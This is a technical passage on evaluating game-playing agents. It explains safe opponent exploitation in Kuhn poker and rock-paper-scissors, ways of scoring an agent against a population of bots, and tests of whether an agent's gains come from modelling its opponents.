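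An agent can leave equilibrium to exploit an opponent and still guarantee the game value if it risks only what it has won in expectation, excluding winnings due to luck. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed this in *Safe opponent exploitation*, which they presented at a conference in 2012 and published in a journal in 2015. Not long before, they had stated the opposite as a formal proposition.

### Gifts

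Some mistakes lose money even against an equilibrium player. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) summarises Ganzfried and Sandholm's definition of such mistakes. A gift strategy is an opponent's strategy that fails to be a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Against that equilibrium strategy, the opponent gives up more than the game value, and the excess is the gift. Safe exploitation is possible only in games where the opponent has a gift strategy, and it profits the agent only if the opponent actually gives something away.

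One of their algorithms is Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible. It keeps a balance of gifts, which starts at zero.

1. The agent computes a best response to its model of the opponent, and the exposure of that response.
2. If the exposure is no larger than the balance, the agent plays the best response. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against the model.
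3. After the round, the agent looks at what the opponent did and, in poker, at the card the opponent held. It assumes that the opponent would have played perfectly in every other situation, and works out what its own strategy earns on average against such an opponent.
4. It adds this figure, minus the game value, to the balance.

The balance can't fall below zero, because in step 2 the agent never risks more than it holds. The amount counted in step 3 is never more than the agent's strategy was earning on average. The agent's expected total is therefore at least the game value plus the balance, so it is never below the game value.

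An agent can exploit an opponent before it can safely play the full best response. Ganzfried (*Safe Equilibrium*, 2022) notes that it can also stay safe by playing the best response among strategies within an exposure limit and changing the limit from round to round. If the limit equals the balance, this is McCracken and Bowling's method without the allowance.

The accounting is very cautious in poker. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium except for folding a King to any bet, and the agent uses the equilibrium strategy that bets every King and a third of its Jacks. The opponent then faces a bet while holding a King only when the agent bluffs with a Jack, which happens in 1 hand in 18. If the opponent folds instead of calling, the agent wins 1 chip instead of losing 2, a gain of 3 chips. One observed fold therefore adds 3/18 = 1/6 of a chip to the balance.

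The opponent's mistake is worth 1/6 of a chip per hand to the agent, averaged over all deals. But the agent sees the mistaken fold only once in 18 hands, so its balance grows by 1/108 of a chip per hand. After two of these folds, or about 36 hands, the balance is large enough to cover the exposure of 5/18 from betting every card, which is a best response to this opponent. If folded cards stayed hidden, a careful agent would have to assume that the opponent had folded a Queen, which is not a mistake, and its balance would stay at zero.

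### Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because uniform play is its only equilibrium strategy and every opponent does equally well against it. An agent therefore can't safely win any of the 0.4 a round available from the scissors-heavy bot.

To see why, suppose the agent plays uniformly until some round, when it starts to favour rock. An adversary could play paper in that round and uniformly in all the others. The agent would lose on average in that round and average 0 in the rest, so its expected total would be negative. The same reasoning applies to any other departure from uniform play.

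The safely capturable share is the largest fraction of the available gain that a safe agent could win if it knew the opponent's script. It is zero for the scissors-heavy bot and for the Kuhn opponents Maniac and Nit. Maniac and Nit make no dominated moves, so an agent that starts with an empty balance can never add to it.

Rock-paper-scissors can be extended with a fourth move, forfeit, which loses a point to rock, paper or scissors and ties with another forfeit. No sensible player would use it, because choosing uniformly at random among the other three moves earns more on average, whatever the opponent does. The game value is still 0 and this uniform strategy is still the equilibrium strategy, but it now wins a point whenever the opponent forfeits.

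Suppose the scissors-heavy bot forfeits 5% of rounds and otherwise plays as before. Always playing rock now earns 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.43 per round. A safe agent that knows the bot's script can play uniformly while its balance is zero and play rock whenever the balance is at least 1.

- The first forfeit comes after 20 rounds on average and raises the balance to 1.
- While the agent plays rock, its balance rises by 1 in 62% of rounds, falls by 1 in 19% and stays the same in the rest.
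- The balance returns to zero with a probability of 0.19/0.62, or about 31%, and the agent then has to wait for another forfeit. Otherwise it keeps playing rock for the rest of the match.

On average, the agent waits for about 29 rounds and loses about 11 of the 430 points available over 1,000 rounds. The next table compares results for different forfeit rates.

| Bot forfeits | Ceiling per round | Equilibrium payoff per round | Safely capturable share over 1,000 rounds |
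|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| In 0.5% of rounds | 0.403 | 0.005 | at least 0.71 |
| In 5% of rounds | 0.430 | 0.050 | at least 0.97 |

The figures are lower bounds because a cleverer agent could capture more by risking only part of its balance at a time. The forfeits add little, but the agent can risk what it gains from them to attack the bot's much larger weakness for scissors. A safe agent may therefore gain most from a mistake that hardly changes the ceiling.

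### Allowing a fixed loss

An agent in the original game can do almost as well if the rules let it lose a small amount. Suppose its expected total over the match may fall as low as −*b* points. It can start with a balance of *b* and play rock against the scissors-heavy bot whenever the balance is at least 1. The bot plays scissors three times as often as paper, so the probability that the balance ever runs out is (1/3)^*b*. If it does run out, the agent has to play uniformly for the rest of the match.

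| Permitted loss over the match | Share captured in a long match |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.67 |
| 2 points | 0.89 |
| 3 points | 0.96 |

If the agent is allowed to lose one point in a match with 400 points on offer, the share it captures rises from zero to two-thirds. A tenth of a point is enough if the agent never risks more than half its balance. It would play rock with a probability equal to half the balance and choose at random otherwise. This would typically increase the balance from a tenth of a point to 2 points in about 30 rounds, after which the agent could play rock every time. These figures assume that the agent knows which move the bot favours. If it doesn't, it can watch the bot while playing uniformly, which takes time but risks none of the balance.

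This explains how McCracken and Bowling's programs kept nearly all their winnings in a game with no gifts. Their allowance of 7.5 points was tiny compared with what they won from weak opponents, but it was enough for them to start exploiting those opponents.

Another way to weaken the requirement is to make it probabilistic. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's. With high probability, the agent's expected payoff is above the game value. This protects the agent from an unlucky sample, but if the opponent plays one way as bait and then switches, the new strategy may be outside the set.

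### Starting from an approximate equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on. In a game as large as no-limit hold'em, programs generally solve a simplified version and translate the result to the full game, so their starting strategy is already somewhat exploitable. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game value with the starting strategy's worst-case payoff. Their version of the algorithm counts gifts relative to that lower payoff and guarantees the agent at least that much. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* uses a similar standard, called adaptation safety, under which exploiting an opponent must not make the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

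The lower standard can change the answer. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent starts from a slightly wrong equilibrium that plays 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors. Its worst-case payoff is −0.01 a round, against an opponent who always plays paper. Relative to that payoff, the agent gains 0.01 a round even against an opponent who plays the exact equilibrium, and 0.014 a round against the scissors-heavy bot. After about 71 rounds against the bot, the agent has gained enough to play rock.

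If the balance runs out, which happens a third of the time, the agent must save again. It spends about 106 rounds saving on average and captures about 0.9 of the available gain over 1,000 rounds, whereas an agent with the exact equilibrium captures nothing. The difference comes entirely from the permitted loss, which is now 10 points over the match. Evaluators comparing agents under this standard should publish each agent's starting exposure, because a less exact starting strategy gives an agent more freedom to exploit.

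### Safety for an agent that sees only its own payoff

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms guarantee safety but not how much the agent will win from a weak opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) provides both guarantees for an agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took. This is a natural assumption in poker, where the agent sees how the opponent responded to its line of play but not how they would have responded to the alternatives.

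They measure external regret against two comparators at once. If the cost of a round runs from 0 to 1 and the safe strategy plays every action with a probability of at least δ, then over *T* rounds

- the agent's expected regret against the safe strategy is at most 1
- its expected regret against the best fixed strategy grows in proportion to √*T*/δ, apart from logarithmic factors.

When the safe strategy is an equilibrium strategy, the first limit means the agent can end up at most 1 unit below the game value. One unit is 2 points in rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs run from −1 to 1.

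The algorithm mixes the safe strategy with a learning algorithm similar to Hedge. At first it gives the learner a tiny weight of 1/*R*, where *R* is a limit on the learner's regret. It estimates how much better the best action would have done than the safe strategy, and when the gap exceeds 2*R*, it restarts the learner with double the weight. By then the agent has gained enough over the safe strategy to offset what it might lose at the higher weight. If this keeps happening, the learner's weight eventually reaches 1.

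This takes a long time with the settings used in the proof. For a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors, *R* is about 141, so the learner starts with a weight of 0.7%. The scissors-heavy bot gives up 0.2 a round on the 0-to-1 scale, so the gap takes about 1,400 rounds to reach 2*R*. The match ends before the weight first doubles, so the agent captures less than 1% of the available gain. Even over a million rounds, it would capture at most about half. The agent with a permitted loss of 2 points captured 0.89, but it knew the bot's script. Müller and colleagues note that earlier algorithms already achieved both guarantees for agents that can see what every action would have earned, as a rock-paper-scissors player can.

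Some of the slowness is unavoidable. Müller and colleagues prove that if an agent's loss against the safe strategy stays constant, its regret against the best strategy must in some cases be at least of order √(*T*/δ). A safe strategy that rarely tries an action provides little evidence about it, and the agent can't experiment freely without risking a larger loss. If the safe strategy always takes the same action, an earlier result shows that the agent can't have both constant loss and regret that grows more slowly than the length of the match.

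The equilibrium strategies of Kuhn poker never make certain moves, such as opening with a bet on a Queen. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their agent to moves that its equilibrium strategy sometimes makes. The agent's guarantee is then only relative to the best strategy built from those moves, which can earn well below the ceiling. Against the opponent who folds Kings, for example, the agent would never learn to bet a Queen.

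The algorithm was tested over 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker, with each experiment repeated five times. Against an opponent who bluffed with every Jack but otherwise played the equilibrium, the equilibrium player won nothing extra. The algorithm matched the equilibrium player at first, then began to win at about the same rate as an unrestricted learner, which had lost money early on. Against an opponent who played at random in a fifth of hands, the algorithm did only slightly better than the equilibrium player. The settings used in the proof look too cautious to produce such gains in 1,000 hands, so the experiments presumably used less cautious ones.

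### Should the safe amount be the denominator?

An evaluator could divide an agent's gain by the safely capturable amount instead of the full available gain, because an agent required to play safely arguably shouldn't be penalized for doing so. When the full gain is the denominator, an equilibrium player who wins nothing from Nit gets a captured share of 0, the same as an agent that was free to take risks but failed to notice that Nit never bluffs. Using the safe amount distinguishes the two and also shows when a safe agent has left gifts unused.

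But the safe amount works poorly as a denominator. It is zero in rock-paper-scissors and against any opponent who gives no gifts, so the ratio is undefined in some of the simplest tests. It also depends on the length of the match. Against the bot that forfeits in 0.5% of rounds, simply waiting for a forfeit captures about 0.16 of the available gain in 100 rounds, 0.71 in 1,000 and 0.97 in 10,000. The safe amount can also rise from zero to most of the ceiling when the rules permit a one-point loss, which few users of an agent would care about.

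The ratio is also harder to interpret because it can exceed 1. An agent that plays rock from the first round against that bot wins about 403 points in 1,000 rounds, while the simple safe rule wins about 288. The resulting ratio of 1.4 reflects the risk the agent took rather than an error in the ceiling. In poker, the evaluator would also have to search over strategies that depend on both the balance and the cards, which takes much more computation than finding an ordinary best response.

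The full available gain is the better default because it doesn't change with the agent's instructions. If the agent was told to play safely, the evaluator can give the safe amount as a second benchmark, along with the permitted loss and the match length. An agent that safely wins 250 points from the bot that forfeits in 0.5% of rounds has captured 62% of the available gain and at most 87% of what it could have won without risking the game value.

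## Scoring an agent over a population of opponents

An agent that always plays rock captures everything available from the scissors-heavy bot without looking at any of its moves. A score against one opponent can't distinguish this agent from an agent that watched the bot and worked out the right reply. Testing against many opponents with different weaknesses helps, because no fixed move does well against all of them. But the evaluator then has to combine the results into one score, and the method used can change which agent ranks first.

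### Return, largest loss and the aggregate score

The 43 bots that Lanctot and colleagues use come from two competitions that Billings ran. Most are competitors' entries, and 18 are simpler bots that filled out the first competition. An agent plays 1,000-round matches against all of them and receives three scores:

- Population return is its average number of points per match, with every bot counting equally.
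- Within-population exploitability is its largest average loss to any single bot in the set.
- The aggregate score is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

| Player | Description | Population return | Largest loss to any bot | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Winner of the second competition | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | Winner of the first competition | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
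| PopRL | Neural network trained against the 43 bots and a copy of itself | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B | Language model that predicts the opponent's next move | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| ContRM | Regret-minimising learner that never trained against the bots | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Uniform play | Chooses at random | 0 | 9.31 | −9.31 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, both more than 20 years old, keep a large set of prediction methods and use whichever has worked best so far in the match. PopRL borrows an idea from the restricted Nash response. In each training match, it plays a copy of itself with a set probability and a random bot otherwise, so it learns to exploit the bots while the copy searches for weaknesses in its play.

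These results date from 2023. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on the same bots. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rock-paper-scissors programs, each designed to beat a mixture of its earlier ones. The best version of this method had an average aggregate score of 122.1. Another language model, Gemma 3, chose its moves directly and scored 126.0. One of Gemini's programs had a population return of 238.3, behind only Greenberg and Iocaine Powder among the bots. But no run with the same settings had an aggregate score above 148.1, so this program must have lost at least 90 points a match to one of the bots. None of these entries came close to Greenberg. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, though, and newer ones may do better.

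### Why uniform play appears to lose

Uniform play's largest expected loss is 0, so the reported loss of 9.31 is mostly luck. A uniform player's score in a 1,000-round match has a standard deviation of about 26 points. Averaging 50 matches against each bot, as Lanctot and colleagues appear to have done, reduces this to about 3.7 points. The worst of 43 such averages would typically be about 8 points below zero.

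The same strategy is also one of the 43 bots, called RandBot, and in that role its largest loss is only 1.20. RandBot's results are averages over 1,000 matches per opponent, so luck affects them much less. An evaluator should therefore compare largest losses only between agents that have played equal numbers of matches.

Lanctot and colleagues give a Q-learning agent an aggregate score of 8.10, a printing error that makes it look better than uniform play. The score should be −9.14, which is the agent's return of −0.52 minus its largest loss of 8.62. Hennes and colleagues give the corrected figure.

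### What the aggregate score rewards

An agent with a good average return can still lose heavily to one opponent. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs without any information about their opponents, the programs averaged 135.3 points a match against the 43 bots but lost 614.2 to their worst opponent. Subtracting the largest loss from the return penalises this, but the loss need not have the same weight as the return.

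Half the aggregate score equals the average return an agent would get if it met a randomly chosen bot in half of its matches and its worst opponent in the other half. This mix is pessimistic for an ordinary tournament but optimistic if the agent faces a determined adversary. Changing the weight on the largest loss can reverse close rankings. Chinchilla 70B ranks above ContRM when the return and the largest loss count equally, but below it if the largest loss counts 1.25 times as much. If the largest loss counts less than half as much as the return, PopRL overtakes Iocaine Powder.

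The 6.7-point gap between the aggregate scores of Chinchilla 70B and ContRM is also small compared with the noise. Chinchilla 70B played only ten matches against each bot, so its largest loss has a standard error of around 8 points.

A bigger problem is that an agent's largest loss to any bot can be far below its exposure. PiBot, one of the 43, plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi. An adversary who knows the sequence wins all 1,000 rounds, but none of the other bots looks for it, and PiBot's largest loss is 81 points. Its aggregate score is −76, but would be about −995 if the score used its true exposure instead of its largest loss.

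### Points or captured shares

Very weak bots dominate an agent's mean score. Chinchilla 70B won between 846 and 1,000 points a match from each of six bots, including one that always plays rock and one that cycles through the three moves. These six accounted for two-thirds of its population return. It averaged 79 points against the other 37. The smallest Chinchilla model had a population return of 110, but it averaged −13 against those 37 bots, so its positive return came entirely from the same six.

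An invented example with four opponents shows how this affects a ranking. The baseline is 0, and all figures except the shares are in points per match.

| Opponent | Ceiling | Agent A wins | Agent B wins | A's captured share | B's captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 1,000 | 950 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Weak | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fairly strong | 100 | 10 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
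| Strong | 50 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Average | 387.5 | 265 | 254 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Agent A scores more points on average because it beats the weakest opponent so heavily, but Agent B captures more than twice as large a share of the available exploitation from a typical opponent.

Dividing the average points by the average ceiling would leave A ahead. The average learned ceiling for the 43 bots was 420.3 points, so by this measure Greenberg, which ranked first, captured at most about 69% of the total available gain, PopRL 61% and Chinchilla 70B 48%.

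Averaging the shares has the opposite weakness, since the strongest opponents can dominate the average. Other bots won at most 3.65 points a match from Greenberg, while Chinchilla 70B lost 39.8 to it. With 3.65 as the ceiling, Chinchilla's share is −10.9, which alone lowers an average over 43 bots by 0.25. Results against such opponents are better reported in raw points.

### Two ways to win a poker competition

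The Annual Computer Poker Competition ran from 2006 to 2017, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). Programs played each deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce luck. The competition had two rules for choosing a winner:

- Total bankroll ranks programs by their average winnings against all the others.
- Instant runoff removes the program with the lowest average, recalculates the averages among those left, and repeats this until one remains.

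Suppose an exploiter wins 900 points from a very weak program but loses 50 to a solid one, and the solid program wins only 200 from the weak one. The exploiter wins on total bankroll, with 850 points to the solid program's 250. Under instant runoff, the weak program is eliminated first and its losses no longer count. The solid program then wins the remaining match by 50 points.

Total bankroll therefore rewards exploitation, but only if there are weak programs to exploit. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) reports that one program, Hyperborean3p, won the 2012 three-player event under both rules. The other three programs lost an average of only 4 to 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so no single weak opponent determined the total bankroll result.

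### Adversaries with limited skill

Neither poker rule, total bankroll or instant runoff, measures exploitability, and exploitability is a poor predictor of who wins under either. *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) cites an experiment in which a set of Leduc strategies all played each other. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 for total bankroll and 0.30 for instant runoff. The paper also notes that the runoff winner of a 2010 hold'em event was more exploitable than three of the programs it beat.

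Some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation* (Davis, 2015) compares two simple hold'em players, one that always raises and one that always folds. The player that always raises is almost five times as exploitable, but it loses the most it can only against an opponent who plays each hand exactly right. The player that always folds loses the most it can to nearly everyone.

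Davis and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the perfect adversary with several weaker ones. Each adversary is modeled by a response function, a rule that takes the agent's strategy and returns an opponent's strategy. The agent's score is its payoff against that opponent. Davis shows that many familiar measures can be defined this way, with an adversary that picks the best strategy from a limited set.

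| The adversary can choose from | What the agent's payoff measures |
|---|---|
| One fixed strategy | Its result in an ordinary match |
| The 43 bots | Its largest loss within the population |
| Strategies that treat similar poker hands alike | Its loss to an adversary with a coarse view of the game |
| Every possible strategy | Its full exposure |

In rock-paper-scissors, PiBot and a bot that always plays rock both have an exposure of 1 point a round. An adversary who counts moves and beats the most common one would win almost every round against the rock player and roughly break even against PiBot. Testing both bots against a series of adversaries, from simple to perfect, would show that PiBot's weakness is much harder to find.

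Which of two strategies does better can depend on the adversary's skill. Davis compared two hold'em strategies. The first lost much less than the second to a perfect adversary, but it lost more to adversaries with a coarse view of the cards, even when that view was about twice as detailed as the one used to train both strategies.

Davis and colleagues also trained Leduc strategies against an adversary that learned from a limited number of samples of their play. Each trained strategy earned more than an equilibrium player against adversaries with no more samples than the one it had trained against, but adversaries with many more samples could exploit it. Full exposure is the right measure if an opponent might obtain the agent's code, but for ordinary opponents, a curve of the agent's losses against adversaries of increasing skill is more informative.

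### Separate requirements instead of one score

In 2004, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed judging a learning agent by three requirements. After a learning period, and with high probability, it should do the following:

1. Against any opponent in a chosen target class, it should earn close to the best-response payoff.
2. Against a copy of itself, it should earn close to what the best equilibrium for both players would give.
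3. Against anyone else, it should earn close to the payoff it can guarantee, which is the game value in a zero-sum game.

The second requirement matters in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of an agent can both gain by cooperating. In a two-player zero-sum game, two copies that alternate seats average zero however they play, so any agent meets this requirement. The first and third requirements correspond to a high captured share and low exposure.

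A large win against one opponent can't compensate for failing a requirement, which is an advantage over the aggregate score. However, whether an agent passes depends mostly on which bots are in the target class. If it contains all 43 bots, even Greenberg fails the first requirement by a wide margin, because it earns at least 132 points a match less than the average ceiling. An agent that handles only bots with fixed move frequencies could pass if the class contained only those bots.

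An evaluator can also publish both the return and the largest loss and let readers choose the balance. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Chinchilla 70B and ContRM are both on the frontier among the players in the first table that never trained against the 43 bots, if the two competition winners are left out, because one wins more and the other loses less to its worst opponent. Uniform play is also on it once its true largest loss of 0 replaces the noisy 9.31. Adding Greenberg back leaves only Greenberg and uniform play on the frontier.

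### Who is in the population?

The meaning of a population score depends on which opponents are in the population. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a language model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots and treated an average near zero as a success, because the aim was to avoid exploitation. Against a population of weak bots, the same average would mean that the agent had captured almost none of the available exploitation.

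Even repeating one opponent in the population can change which agent scores highest. Hennes and colleagues also scored agents in 100-hand matches of Leduc against an equilibrium player, a player who always calls and a player who always folds. Their best agent averaged 49.3 a match, compared with 39.8 for equilibrium play. It won much more than equilibrium play did from the caller, but less from the folder. If the population had three copies of the folder instead of one, equilibrium play would average 46.9 and their best agent 46.4.

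Larger populations have the same problem. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for "Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games"*, ranked 18 types of rock-paper-scissors agent in a pool of 54 agents and again in a pool of 19, and the rank correlation was only 0.65. A recurrent neural network came first in the larger pool and a reinforcement learner in the smaller one. The main paper attributes the recurrent networks' high scores mainly to predictable opponents. One recurrent network still came first in a nine-agent pool that excluded the most exploitable types, so its lead did not depend entirely on them.

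Deng and colleagues also counted 177 cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking can agree with every match result. The count is weak evidence by itself, because deciding every pairing by coin toss would produce about 204. They then ranked the agents using a method based on evolutionary competition. Uniform play came first because it avoided heavy losses, even though it exploits nobody.

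An agent's scores against opponents it trained against also overstate how well it will do against new ones. A neural network that Lanctot and colleagues trained against all 43 bots averaged about 220 points a match. When they trained it against 33 bots and tested it against the other ten, repeating this with 50 different splits, it averaged 120 to 130. PopRL scored 258.00 against bots it had trained against, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of Chinchilla 70B or ContRM.

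Random splits may still make the test too easy. Several pairs of bots have nearly identical scores. Marble and Granite, for example, have returns of 148.7 and 149.3 and largest losses of 241.0 and 241.8. If two bots play alike, a random split can put one in training and the other in the test, and an ordinary average counts the same style of play twice. An evaluator can group bots by how they play, hold out whole groups and give each group equal weight. If the evaluator has good information about how often the agent will meet each opponent in use, weights based on those frequencies are better still.

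## Whether the gain comes from modelling the opponent

Testing an agent on unfamiliar opponents shows whether its skill carries over, but not how it wins. An agent can beat opponents it has never met by playing soundly, by using one fixed strategy that happens to suit most of them, or by watching each opponent and adjusting. Only the third method can involve modelling the opponent, which means predicting what a particular opponent will do from its observed play and using that prediction to choose moves.

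### Splitting the gain

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of the scissors-heavy bot and a rock-heavy bot, which plays 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. The ceiling against each is 0.4 a round.

| The agent always plays | Against the scissors-heavy bot | Against the rock-heavy bot | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Paper | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

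Always playing rock is the pool best response, meaning the single non-adapting strategy that earns the most on average over a set of opponents. It earns 0.2 a round without modelling anyone. An agent that averages 0.3 has a captured share of 0.75, but it has won only half of what knowing the opponent adds:

(agent's payoff − pool best response's payoff) / (ceiling − pool best response's payoff) = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5

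The available gain therefore has three parts. The first comes from sound play and equals whatever an equilibrium strategy wins above the game value. The second comes from tuning a fixed strategy to the pool and equals the pool best response's payoff minus the equilibrium strategy's payoff. The third is the remainder up to the ceiling, which a player can earn only by playing differently against different opponents. An agent that earns less than the pool best response may still be adapting, but slowly or badly.

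In rock-paper-scissors, an evaluator can choose the pool so that fixed strategies gain nothing. Adding an equal number of bots that play paper 60% of the time makes the three moves equally common across the pool, so the pool best response earns 0 and any real gain must come from adapting.

Poker pools are harder to balance, but the evaluator can compute the pool best response exactly by treating the opponent's identity as one more hidden card in an ordinary best-response calculation. Averaging the opponents' probability tables gives the wrong answer, because an opponent's first action in a hand is evidence of which opponent it is. For example, Murgoci and colleagues trained their agent against seven weak Kuhn opponents, and only three of them ever pass with a King when acting first. Those three call a later bet 53% of the time on average, compared with 66% for all seven tables.

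The published tables are enough to work out the pool best response to these seven opponents. In the first seat, it bets with a King and passes with the other cards. If the opponent then bets, it calls with a Queen and folds a Jack. In the second seat, it bets with any card after a pass and folds only a Jack after a bet. The next table shows what it earns per hand, averaged over the two seats.

| Player | Average payoff from the seven opponents | Increase over the row above |
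|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.079 | 0.079 (above the game value of 0) |
| Pool best response | 0.231 | 0.152 |
| Best response to each opponent | 0.406 | 0.175 |

A player with no memory of earlier hands can therefore win 57% of the available gain. The agent in *AlphaExploitem* earned 0.38, which is 94% of the ceiling. With the pool best response as the baseline, it captured 0.149 of an available 0.175, or 85%. This score is still high, and it is much harder to explain without adaptation than the 94% is.

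### Hiding the history

An evaluator can hide an agent's record of earlier play to test whether the agent uses it. Murgoci and colleagues did this with their trained network, which could still see its cards and the betting in the current hand. The payoffs below are averages over eight training runs.

| Opponents | With history | History hidden | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, met in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.407 |
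| Leduc, unseen | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.535 |
| Kuhn, met in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.079 |
| Kuhn, unseen | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.038 |

Hiding the history reduced the agent's winnings by about half in Leduc and by about three-quarters against the Kuhn training opponents. This is good evidence that the network relies on the history, because nothing else differed between the two conditions.

Murgoci and colleagues go further and call the gap a lower bound on the gain from the record, arguing that the masked network already exploits weak players. As evidence, they say it earns more than equilibrium play against both sets of Leduc opponents, but it does so only against the training opponents and earns slightly less against the unseen ones. They also note that the masked network does no better than an agent trained only against versions of itself, and suspect that the masked network has overfitted to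 its training opponents.

If the masked network is a poor player, though, the gap probably overstates the gain that required a record, because a better player without a record would narrow it. No player without a record can earn more than the pool best response, so the agent's lead over any such player is an upper bound on that gain.

In Kuhn poker, the gap for the training opponents is 0.29 a hand, but the agent's lead over the pool best response is only 0.15. About half of the gap therefore reflects the masked network's poor play rather than opponent modelling.

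Against the seven unseen Kuhn opponents, the agent earned 0.10 a hand with its record and only 0.03 without it, so it clearly used the record. But a fixed strategy would have done at least as well. The pool best response to the seven training opponents, used unchanged, would earn 0.116 a hand from the unseen ones.

Training did little to teach the masked network that fixed strategy. The record was empty only at the start of each training session, so the network got little training in playing without one. It also trained against strong opponents, which discouraged a strategy as exposed as the pool best response, whose exposure is 0.25 chips a hand.

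A fairer comparison is with an agent trained without a record. Murgoci and colleagues trained one against the same kinds of opponents, using the original AlphaHoldem design without the history encoder. They report that the full agent did better against every opponent, which supports the claim that the record helps, but the paper shows the simpler agent's scores only in graphs. The simpler agent also used the settings chosen for the full agent, so separate tuning might have improved it. In Leduc, computing the pool best response would show how much of the full agent's 1.10 required a record.

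### Wrong histories and changed opponents

Hiding the history can also make an agent look adaptive when it isn't. Suppose an agent plays at random until its history contains ten rounds and then always plays rock. Hiding the history keeps it playing at random, so its payoff falls, even though it never looks at what the opponent did.

Giving the agent another opponent's history shows whether its gain comes from modelling the opponent. The table shows average payoffs over the pool of scissors-heavy and rock-heavy bots, excluding the first few rounds. The ideal adapter knows the two types of bot and plays the best response to the pool when it has no history.

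| Agent | Own opponent's history | History hidden | The other bot's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plays rock after ten rounds | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ideal adapter | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The ideal adapter does worst with the wrong history because it commits to the wrong reply. It plays rock against the rock-heavy bot, earning 0, and paper against the scissors-heavy bot, losing 0.4. The evaluator has to keep the false record throughout the test, or the agent will start to correct its play from the new rounds.

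Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a similar mismatch to decide whether a set of opponents is worth testing on. They draw two opponents at random and measure how far the best response to one falls short of the ceiling against the other. For three bots that each repeat a single move, the average shortfall is 1 point a round, so an agent has a lot to gain from telling them apart. This measure can overstate that gain, because an agent that ignores its opponent may have a better option than the best response to a randomly chosen one. For the scissors-heavy and rock-heavy bots, the average shortfall is 0.3, but the pool best response falls short by only 0.2.

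Swapping the opponent midway through a match rules out other explanations for the gain. If the rock-heavy bot replaces the scissors-heavy one, an agent that always plays rock never recovers, and neither does one that identifies its opponent only once. An agent that recovers must still be responding to what happens in the match. The swap also measures how fast an agent recovers.

An evaluator can test whether an agent notices the order of moves as well as their frequencies by using bots that play each move equally often but follow different rules. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) uses two such bots. In 90% of rounds, the climbing bot plays the move that beats its own previous move, so paper follows rock. The descending bot usually plays the move that loses to its previous one, so scissors follows rock. An agent that only counts moves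 breaks even against both.

If the other two moves share the remaining 10% equally, the most an agent can earn is 0.85 a round against either bot. A fixed rule can still earn half of that, averaged across the two bots. Playing scissors after the bot's rock, rock after its paper and paper after its scissors earns 0.85 a round against the climbing bot and 0 against the descending one. Adding a third bot that usually repeats its previous move brings the rule's average down to 0, because the rule loses 0.85 a round to it.

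Yet a slightly longer rule does well against all three. It predicts that the bot will repeat the step between its last two moves, and plays the winning reply. This earns about 0.72 a round, or 85% of the ceiling, without storing any statistics. The rule is fixed, but it predicts each bot's next move from that bot's own play, so it minimally meets the definition of opponent modelling. An evaluator who reports a pool best response therefore has to state how much history the response can use. In poker, the natural choice is the current hand only.

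### Adapting without a prediction

An agent can adapt without predicting its opponent's moves. A reward learner records how much each of its own moves has earned in each situation and chooses the one with the best record. The Q-learning programs that Lanctot and colleagues trained to exploit their 43 bots worked this way. Riemer and colleagues use a small learner of the same type as a reference player. Over 100 rounds against bots that always repeat one move, this learner scored 0.083 points a round below the ceiling, which gives a captured share of about 0.92.

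In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns from rewards can play identically to one that predicts its opponent's moves. For example, the counting agent bases its choices on what each move would have earned, but it chooses the same moves as an agent that estimates the bot's move frequencies and plays the best response to them. We therefore can't tell which method the agent uses from its play under a single set of payoffs.

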